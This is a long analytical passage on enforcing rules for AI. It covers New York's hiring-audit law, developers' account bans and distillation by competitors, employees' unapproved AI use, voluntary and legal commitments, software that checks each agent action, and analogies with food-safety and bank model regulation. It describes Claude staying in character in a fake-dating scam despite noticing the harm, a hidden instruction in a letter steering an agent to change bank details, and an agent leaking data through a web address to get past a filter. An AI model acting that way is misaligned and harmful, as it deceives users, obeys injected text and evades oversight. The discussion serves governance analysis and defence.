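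The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information and complaint line, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP had received very few real complaints and had not looked into why.

The review also covered 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already examined. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance among them, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

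The 17 are potential violations, and an investigation might clear some of the companies. DCWP took the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where Gerchick works, so the sample included only employers that had published something. The comparison is good evidence that DCWP missed faults in documents it reviewed, but it cannot show how many employers were ignoring the law.

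Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office found that the law allows such investigations but that DCWP rarely conducted them. The text of the law supports the Comptroller's office. It gives DCWP no special power to demand an employer's records, but it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations without requiring a complaint first.

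### DCWP's reply and developments in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller's office that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But an agency that receives hardly any complaints and does not look for violations itself would see little evidence even if many employers broke the law. The point about resources is more reasonable, because checking whether the law covers an employer's tool requires finding out how recruiters use it.

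DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, track them from start to finish, monitor the yearly audits, bring in technical experts, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff found. The accepted changes should help DCWP judge the audits it obtains, but they should help much less with finding employers that never published one.

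The agency has since had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In November, ten months after he started, the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that DCWP had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In a speech that autumn, Levine set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

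There is little sign yet that this has reached Local Law 144. In late August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page announced no penalties or rule changes and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, though DCWP could have imposed penalties without announcing them there. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

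### What the law has achieved

The law has produced new information. Gerchick and colleagues turned the 116 audits into a public dataset for comparing tools, auditors and years. Without the audits that employers published and outsiders collected, the Comptroller's staff could not have shown that DCWP's checks were poor. The law also created work for a new kind of auditing firm. Eleven such firms produced the 44 reports, but this market helps applicants only if the audits are good.

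Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers stop and consider what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told them that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. The law changed that decision, though the only evidence is one company's account. The change may not have made hiring fairer, since the company's recruiters could be more biased than the software. Nobody has to audit the recruiters, so applicants cannot compare the two.

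No one knows whether discrimination has fallen. The best evidence would be impact ratios for the same tool over several years, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these successors used data from the same period as the earlier reports, and the lack of version numbers made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed.

Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by what they do, so any program that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer gave the score. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool, but registration alone would not expose an employer that wrongly claimed to have no such tool. The city could also require every large employer to state each year whether any software scores its applicants, and to name it. An employer that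 published nothing would then be committing a violation that DCWP could detect from its own records, and a false statement would be easier to prove than a wrong opinion about what "substantially" means.

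## Enforcing rules of use on customers, employees and developers

New York's consumer protection agency can seldom see which employers score applicants with software. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is better placed to enforce its rules, because every customer request passes through those servers and it can close an account without going to court. Employers see less of what their staff do with AI, and outsiders have little ability to check whether developers keep their own promises.

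### How developers police their customers

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its policy on violence. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of a violation. Trained reviewers then read flagged conversations in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, investigate further or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. If a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists milder sanctions, such as warnings and limits on sharing content. Users can appeal.

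A large service needs human reviewers because serious misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of its 100 million users are planning violence, and an automated system flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. The system would flag about 100,000 innocent people, including novelists and worried parents, and only about one flag in 1,100 would be right.

Anthropic works in a similar way. Its investigators also follow up leads from intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. A copy of the company's help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) shows that by April 2026 it was introducing identity checks for a few uses of Claude. Identity checks make it harder for a banned person to return under a new name, but they do little against someone who uses another person's account.

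Some violations can't be detected from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps whose operators had Claude play romantic partners. In two weeks, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to people who were paying to keep chatting. The operators' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing inside a chat revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

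### What a count of bans leaves out

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The figures below come from its February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 updates.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

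The number of bans fell by more than a third and then more than doubled. Misuse may have changed that much, or the cause may have been a change in the number of users, the quality of detection or the rules. The two earlier updates mention only violations of the usage policy. The latest also mentions the terms of service and the rules on the countries where people may use Claude, so the three totals may not count bans for the same kinds of violation.

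Anthropic overturned about one ban in 850 in the latest period. This is weak evidence that the other bans were correct, because fewer than 4% of them led to an appeal. Someone with a disposable account has no reason to appeal, and an innocent user may switch to another chatbot.

The total also does not show how much misuse Anthropic missed. If its systems caught 90% of abusive accounts, 1.45 million bans would imply about 1.6 million such accounts, but if they caught 10%, there would be 14.5 million. A rise in bans could therefore reflect better detection or more misuse.

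A developer could estimate how much abuse it misses by having reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations, though this would reduce users' privacy. It could also compare two detection methods. Suppose one method finds 1,000 abusive accounts and another finds 800, with 400 on both lists. The second method caught 40% of the accounts the first one found. If it also catches 40% of all abusive accounts, there are about 2,000 of them, and the two methods together missed 600. The true number would be higher if some users are good at hiding from both. Anthropic's published totals include no such estimate.

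Companies describe only a small and unusual selection of cases in detail. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it knew enough about to assess the attackers' techniques. It describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it had found, rather than typical misuse.

It is also hard to calculate a rate from OpenAI's case reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for producing covert political propaganda. It does not give the number of accounts in either group. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention, so the bans may have prevented little harm, at least in the short term.

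### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI also ban companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often make cheaper versions of their own models by distilling them, but they forbid competitors to distil them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to one company, Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, though it says it has high confidence in them.

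According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it was closing thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, and that the rate had risen sharply in the summer. OpenAI says it aims to make copying its models slower and more expensive and to leave copiers with less material. That is more realistic than trying to stop copying altogether. However, the number of closed accounts does not show whether the policy is working. Better measures would be how many answers a copier obtains before a ban and how much each answer costs.

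Both companies also limit what a copier can learn from each answer by hiding most of the reasoning that their models write before answering and giving users a summary instead. 新智元 describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one version of a small model on a larger model's full reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers. The version trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore keeps useful training data from copiers, although Anthropic reports that several companies found ways to extract it from Claude.

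In one of Anthropic's cases, technical safeguards led a copier to switch targets. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other generally available models, and eventually gave up. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

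### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user in Canada while scanning for misuse, including use that might further violence. OpenAI banned the user but did not tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

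The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded a ChatGPT ban by using a second account. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this account only after the police released the shooter's name.

OpenAI had detected a violation and imposed its usual sanction, yet the user still had access to ChatGPT. Neither news report shows that ChatGPT contributed to the killings, or that a call to the police in June would have prevented them. A ban that worked would have taken away only one tool, and someone outside the company would still have had to deal with the danger the person posed.

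OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, strengthen its rules on contacting the police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. In April it explained that its criteria for referring users to the police are flexible, because a user may pose a credible risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Flexible criteria should lead OpenAI to refer more people who are dangerous, but also more who have only written something alarming. To judge whether the balance is right, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI refers and what the police find.

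### Models that people run themselves

A developer can't ban anyone from a model whose weights are public. People can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't read their prompts, and can train it further to weaken its refusals. The developer may put rules in the licence, but it has to find violators and persuade a court to act. A cloud company that hosts the model can still enforce rules on its own customers.

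One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) suggests that a determined user can easily do without a closed model. In October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

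In other reports, the user described teams running open-weight Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The campaign against Takaichi had little effect, and many of its posts got no response. OpenAI learned about it only because the user came back for help editing the report. If the user had done that with a local model too, OpenAI would have seen only a refused request.

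Distillation can create the same problem for models whose weights are secret. Anthropic warns that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. If its developer then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can use those abilities, and Anthropic cannot stop them by closing an account.

### Employees who use AI without permission

Employers have a similar problem when staff use outside AI tools without approval, which security specialists call shadow AI. A caseworker at the council might paste a claimant's letter, including details of an illness, into a free chatbot on a phone to get a summary. The council's policy forbids this, but its software records only what staff do with the approved screening tool.

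Employees appear to break rules on AI use often. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, for example by uploading sensitive information to public tools. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a more recent figure of 66% for employees who have used unauthorised AI tools. The two figures measure different things, since an employee can break policy while using an approved tool, and someone whose employer has no policy cannot break it.

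Surveys like these depend on what people are willing to admit. They also count a person who once asked a chatbot to improve an email the same as one who uploads customer records every day. To decide where to act, an employer needs to know which data people upload and why. If caseworkers use a free chatbot because the council gives them no tool for summarising long letters, providing an approved one may reduce violations more than a stricter policy would.

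IBM's 2026 study of data breaches seems to show that a lack of rules contributes to them. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that the study covered 602 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries. Among breached organisations, 68% had no AI governance policy, and 43% had incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Of those that suffered AI-related breaches, 92% lacked proper access controls, which limit who can use a system and what data it can reach.

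These figures do not show that policies prevent breaches, because they describe organisations that had already suffered one. Suppose 680 of 1,000 companies had no AI policy, and policies made no difference to the risk of a breach. If a tenth of each group suffered a breach, 68 of the 100 breached companies would have no policy, the same 68% that IBM found. The figure would be evidence that policies work only if companies without a breach were more likely to have a policy than those with one.

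Even a fair comparison could mislead. Companies that write AI policies probably also spend more on security, and that spending may protect them rather than the policy. On the other hand, a company that monitors its staff closely will discover breaches that a careless company never notices, which would make the policy look harmful.

The case for access controls is stronger, though it is based on how they work rather than on the 92% figure. If the caseworker's account can open only the files assigned to that caseworker, a mistake with a chatbot can expose only those files. A written policy works only if people follow it. An employer could test the two separately by introducing the policy in some departments and the access controls in others, then counting how often staff upload protected data in each.

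IBM's data suggest that employers are not becoming stricter. The share of organisations that require IT department approval before anyone deploys an AI tool fell from 45% to 38%, according to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi. Five of the six controls that IBM measured in both 2025 and 2026 became less common. Employers may have given up on rules that staff ignored, or organisations new to AI may have entered the sample before setting any rules.

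### What developers promised the White House

Developers make rules for themselves as well as for their customers. Starting in July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft and reporting what their models can and cannot do. Sixteen companies had signed by the summer of 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, and the average was a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

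A company that scores zero may still have excellent security for its weights and say nothing about it, since a published description could help thieves. Similarly, when bias audits were missing in New York, outsiders could not tell whether that meant a violation. A high score can overstate how well a company does, because the company can publish a good description of tests that it carries out badly.

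The scores also depend on how Wang and colleagues read the commitments, which are often vague. If a company promises to test its models before release, it is unclear whether a week of testing by its own staff is enough. A strict scorer might require outside testers and a published result, while a lenient one might accept a sentence in a blog post.

Wang and colleagues identify a simpler flaw in the design of the commitments. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them or to tell the public what the companies had done. A government could have asked for regular reports in a standard format and sent inspectors to privately examine sensitive matters, such as the security of model weights.

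Companies still publish their own accounts of their commitments. According to Anthropic's July 2026 summary, voluntary frameworks overlap considerably in their main requirements. This makes compliance less work, since a company can use one set of tests for several promises. It also means that signing five frameworks does not necessarily create five times as many duties as signing one.

### Penalties in California and the European Union

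California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

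That last rule gives a company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less. A framework that says the company "will test every model for 30 days" is easy to violate, so promising "appropriate testing" is much safer for the company, though much less useful to everyone else. Selbst saw the same temptation in impact assessments.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary and carries no fines of its own. It sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

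The Act allows much larger fines than California's SB 53. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be about 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, though penalties for several violations could add up.

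There has been little time to see what either law achieves. SB 53 has applied for less than a year. The Act scheduled the Commission's power to fine these developers to begin only in August 2026, so an investigation opened then would be unlikely to have produced a fine by December. Until regulators bring cases, the penalties are evidence only that lawmakers have adopted a control. The maximum fine will matter less than whether a regulator can discover violations. An attorney general who reads only what companies publish will know about as much about them as Wang and colleagues did.

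### Software that checks each action

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions before a supervisor reads the first log entry. Some engineers therefore argue that written policies and yearly reviews are too slow for automated systems. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a security company's report of attackers moving between computers on a network in 27 seconds. Hardly anyone could read an alert, interpret it and cut off access in that time.

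One proposal is for software that stands between AI systems and an organisation's data and tools, and checks every action against written rules. It would intercept each request, assess the risk, and then allow the request, change it, refuse it or send it to a person. It would also keep a record that nobody could alter undetected. The target is a decision within a tenth of a second.

Suppose the council uses an agent to read claimants' letters and update their files. The rules allow it to add notes but not to change bank details. One letter contains a hidden instruction to send future payments to a different account, and the agent responds by requesting a change to the bank details. The software blocks the request because no rule permits it. This check doesn't depend on why the agent made the request, so it works just as well when the model is opaque.

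In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works for the software company Mashin, makes a theoretical case for this design. McCann starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in mathematical logic. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour will satisfy a given rule. But software can easily check whether a particular request, such as "change these bank details", is on a list of permitted actions. McCann therefore proposes that the AI should only be able to request actions, while a separate program checks each request and carries out those that are permitted.

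Such a program must control every route to the outside world. McCann describes an agent that can query a database, send emails and browse the web, but whose filter checks only the emails. The agent could put confidential data into a web address and send it out through the browser. If every action had to pass through the same checkpoint, the agent could not avoid the check by switching tools.

The theorem rules out a perfect test for all programs, but an imperfect filter may still catch nearly all the violations that occur in practice. McCann accepts that several such filters together can make a system safe enough for many uses, and recommends using them alongside the checkpoint.

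The checkpoint can also miss harmful content in permitted actions. In the browser example, it could read the web address but would have to detect that a string of letters in it was a disguised medical record. The council could avoid this problem by allowing only a short list of websites. The council could not write such a simple rule for letters to claimants, where the agent has to be free to choose its words and may get the facts wrong.

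Rules that depend on meaning or purpose are the hardest to check. The software can stop the council's screening model from rejecting a claim, but it can't check whether the model's scores are fair to people with several jobs. It also wouldn't detect a caseworker who saw a high score and found some other excuse to refuse the claim. McCann excludes bias and the quality of a model's answers from the argument, and points out that the software would enforce a bad policy as strictly as a good one.

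Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi try to address some of these harder questions with machine learning that detects false statements, sensitive data and unusual behaviour. These detectors would also make mistakes, and might be as hard to explain as the model they monitor. If the system sent every doubtful case to a person, those decisions would again be as slow as human review.

Neither proposal includes data from organisations that have used it. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi present theirs as a theoretical design and compare it with three past incidents. The proofs behind McCann's framework have been checked by computer, so there is good reason to believe that the mechanism would enforce its rules if built as described. The proofs cannot show whether an organisation would choose sensible rules, keep them up to date or leave the checkpoint switched on when it became inconvenient.

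A field trial could begin in shadow mode, with the software only recording what it would have blocked. Staff could then review a sample of the actions it would have blocked and the ones it would have allowed. At the council, they might find that the software would have stopped two real attempts to change bank details, but also 300 harmless address corrections. They would then know which rule to rewrite before it affected anyone's claim.

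## Evidence from similar rules for factories and banks

Laws that make AI developers follow their own safety plans are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Governments have regulated factories and banks in a similar way for much longer. An inspector in a meat plant cannot see bacteria, and a bank supervisor cannot follow every calculation behind a bank's loans. In both cases the government requires the organisation to manage the risk itself and then checks how well it does.

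### How management-based regulation works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule by the stage at which the government steps in. For a chemical plant that stores a toxic gas, a technology-based rule would require a particular valve. A performance-based rule would limit how much gas may escape and let the plant choose how to meet the limit. A management-based rule would require the plant to work out how gas could escape, write a plan to prevent it, train its staff and keep records.

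American food safety rules known as HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) are a detailed example of the third kind. A meat processor lists what could contaminate its product at each stage. It identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as cooking, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It also decides how often to check that the limit is met and what to do when a batch misses it. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records, but the processor chooses the control points and limits.

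Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to be most useful where the other two are impractical. A performance-based rule works only if the government can measure the result at a reasonable cost, and a technology-based rule suits an industry whose firms are alike and change slowly. Meat processing meets neither condition, because laboratory results may arrive after the plant has shipped the meat, and plants differ too much for one set of equipment to suit them all.

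AI seems to fit this description well. A council, a hospital and a recruitment firm may use the same developer's model for different purposes, and the developer may replace it within months, so a rule that prescribed one technique would soon be out of date. No single number measures failures as different as a late rent payment, bad medical advice and an unfairly rejected job application.

The approach also relies on firms understanding their own processes better than the government does, and it suits AI less well for that reason. A developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, but it usually can't explain the model's failures as well as a meat processor can explain why undercooked meat is dangerous. Under HACCP, a processor that misses a limit must identify and eliminate the cause. The council in the invented example could treat its screening tool as a control point, set a 6%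 limit on wrongly flagged claims, check the figure monthly and suspend the tool if it exceeded the limit. But neither the council nor its vendor could reliably find the cause in the model's weights. A version of HACCP for opaque models would need a different requirement at that step, such as withdrawing the tool until a new version passed the same tests.

### Whether firms carry out their plans

Coglianese and Lazer treat a firm's response as two decisions, whether to plan and whether to carry out the plan. In one of their examples, a firm has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will not pay $150,000 to look for it. If the government makes the firm look and the firm finds the change, it will probably adopt it without further pressure, so the government needs to require only the planning.

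Massachusetts's Toxic Use Reduction Act requires plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse where the chemicals go and write a plan to use less. A planner authorised by the state certifies the plan, but the plant does not have to follow it or show it to the public. In one survey, about 80% of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This suggests many plans had practical effects, although the plants were reporting on themselves and a single small project was enough to count.

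American environmental impact assessment, on which Selbst drew for algorithms, also relies mainly on a duty to study consequences. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must examine a major project's environmental effects before approving it, but may approve it even if those effects are bad. Such a duty works best when the study uncovers something the organisation is willing to fix. The streaming company's improvements to search and recommendations were of this kind, since they also served its business.

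If a remedy costs a firm more than it saves, the government may have to make the firm adopt it, but this can discourage the firm from looking for remedies. Coglianese and Lazer extend their example by adding a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, which the government would then force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. This changes the firm's expected result from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, even before the cost of the study, so a firm with a free choice would prefer not to do the study.

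Coglianese and Lazer therefore argue that firms required to carry out plans should also have at least some duty to plan openly. The regulator must also be able to judge the plans, or firms will tend to write whichever ones cost them least. California's SB 53 imposes both duties on large AI developers, but it leaves them room to write vague plans that are easy to follow.

### Results in food and chemical plants

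Coglianese and Lazer collected early figures on three American programmes.

| Programme | Measured change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| HACCP for meat and poultry | Salmonella found about 10–60% less often, depending on the product | Before and after the rules took effect in the late 1990s |
| HACCP for food generally | Illness from seven tracked bacteria down 23% | 1996–2001 |
| Chemical accident prevention | Damage claims in the chemical industry down 40% | 1987–1997 |
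| Massachusetts toxics planning | Use of toxic chemicals down 41%, emissions down 87% | 1990–1999 |

These figures compare conditions before and after the rules, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that other causes may explain some of the improvement. The chemical industry's figure is particularly weak evidence because some of the fall may have come before the rules did. The fall is measured from 1987, but the federal rule protecting workers from chemical accidents dates from 1992 and the matching rule for the public from 1996.

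Massachusetts cut its toxic emissions by more than the national average, but so did many other New England states, including some without a comparable law. If plants in a similar state with no planning law had cut theirs by 80%, the law might account for only seven percentage points of Massachusetts's 87% cut. The best comparison would follow similar plants in states with and without such laws for several years before and after the laws took effect. Coglianese and Nash (2006) wrote that there were relatively few empirical studies of management-based strategies.

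Even emissions can be hard to count when the government relies on plants to report them. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that had been under-reporting might report more pollution once it expected checks, even if it was releasing less, so a successful rule could look like a failure. The same could happen with AI incident reports, which should increase at first if a new law makes companies look for incidents properly.

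The Salmonella figures are the strongest of the set because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) took the samples itself and had a baseline from before the rules. Yet when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations of the HACCP rules in 44. In 42 of them, the plant's analysis of its hazards was incomplete. The 47 made up less than 1% of the plants it inspected, so they may not have been typical, but this is a bad result for a programme that seemed to be working.

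One explanation is that even an incomplete plan made plants cleaner. The USDA had also combined HACCP with performance standards for Salmonella and another bacterium, and these numerical limits may have mattered more than the plans. The before-and-after figures don't show how much each contributed. This matters for AI because many AI rules require an analysis but set no limit on the result. New York employers, for example, have to publish impact ratios but do not have to reach a minimum.

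Inspectors struggled to judge the plans. The Food and Drug Administration could visit seafood processors only once a year and examined one product line on each visit. About half the time, that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

The USDA had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they were trained to look for visible problems and could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. An AI regulator could face the same problem with thousands of councils and employers, even if it had enough experts to examine the few companies that train the largest models.

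Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a firm can most easily hide the hazards that only its own expertise would reveal. Outside auditors could make more inspections possible, but an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Lazer suggest better protection for employees who report false records. This could help with AI, since the engineer who noticed an awkward result may be the only person who knows that an impact assessment left it out.

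### Bank supervisors' guidance on models

Banks are the closest parallel because they have relied on models for years to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often called SR 11-7. It covers the risk that a model produces wrong results and the risk that someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

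The two agencies based the guidance on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They expected this to depend on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, so a reviewer should be reasonably independent of the model's developers, understand the technical work, and have enough authority that managers act on the findings. In several of the American cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, the people reviewing AI purchases lacked that influence because they could object to a purchase but had no power to stop it.

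Suppose a bank wants to use a model to predict defaults on its 10,000 loans to small businesses. The bank would first have specialists test the model on past loans that the developers had not used to build it. If the model then predicted that 200 loans would default within a year, the specialists would compare that with the actual number at the end of the year. If 300 had defaulted, the bank would have to find out whether the model was at fault.

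If each loan defaulted independently, chance would almost never produce a gap of 100. But one recession can hurt thousands of businesses at once, so a single bad year does not prove the model is wrong. The specialists could compare its predictions with another model's for the same borrowers, or look at several years of results. If the gap persisted, the bank could correct the estimates, retrain the model or replace it. None of this requires anyone to understand every step of the calculation, although understanding it could help them find the fault sooner.

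The bank may also have a reason to prefer a prediction of defaults that is too low. Banks must hold capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. A model that predicts fewer defaults can let such a bank hold less capital and lend more. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that favours them, and may think the model safe because its results look good for the bank. OpenAI's managers similarly gave too much weight to favourable numbers when they released the GPT-4o update despite their expert testers' doubts.

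According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and the companies that serve them relied heavily on the 2011 guidance, which is good evidence that they adopted it. It is much harder to measure how many bad loans or losses the guidance prevented, because a bank that tested its models carefully was probably careful in other ways too.

### The 2026 revision and generative AI

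On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The revised text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still recommends the main practices. A bank should keep an inventory of its models with enough information to understand their risks. It should normally validate a model before first using it, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

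They also said that supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. In effect, a bank that skips a validation now faces less risk of supervisory action until the model causes problems or an examiner can argue that it is likely to.

One change makes the guidance easier to apply to opaque models. In 2011 the agencies wanted developers to document a model's theory and explain its mathematics in detail. In the revised guidance, they accept that using interpretability tools or comparing results with those of other models may be more practical for some models. They also say that a bank should check whether a purchased model's outputs match what happens later, even if the vendor withholds its code, data and methods. The council could check its screening tool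 the same way if it kept the necessary figures.

But the agencies left out the most opaque systems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can take actions, as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the guidance. The guidance covers a conventional machine-learning model that predicts defaults, but not a language model that writes to customers about their debts. Under the Federal Reserve's text, each bank is still responsible for deciding what controls such a system needs. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that this left bankers to sort out many concerns for themselves.

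The exclusion was partly justified, because the guidance is about models that produce quantitative estimates, which a bank can compare with later results. No later event shows whether a language model's letter to a customer was misleading, rude or good. But the agencies could have given general advice on access, testing and suspension without solving that problem. They said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

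Federal supervisors were reported to be questioning banks about AI governance, vendors and kill switches (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine examination*). In September, an umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

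In November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that deals with AI banks already use. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that American law had called artificial intelligence, and for what they may become. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it fills part of the gap left in April.

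The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By this reasoning, a bank could make an opaque model much safer by removing its ability to move money. This is similar to David C's advice on prompt injection.

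Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes further suggestions that banks monitor rare failures that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and that they test how they would suspend a system and carry on without it. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. The framework could still influence them because it indicates what examiners may ask about, and banks generally want to have an answer ready.

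### How far the comparison with AI holds

Loan defaults are a convenient measure because the bank and its supervisor can usually agree on whether a borrower has stopped paying, and because the bank loses money. The revised guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. Someone whom the model wrongly refuses a loan may suffer more than the bank does, but the refusal isn't counted as a default. The bank also never learns whether that person would have repaid. Similarly, the council doesn't learn whether its tool was right to leave a claim unflagged.

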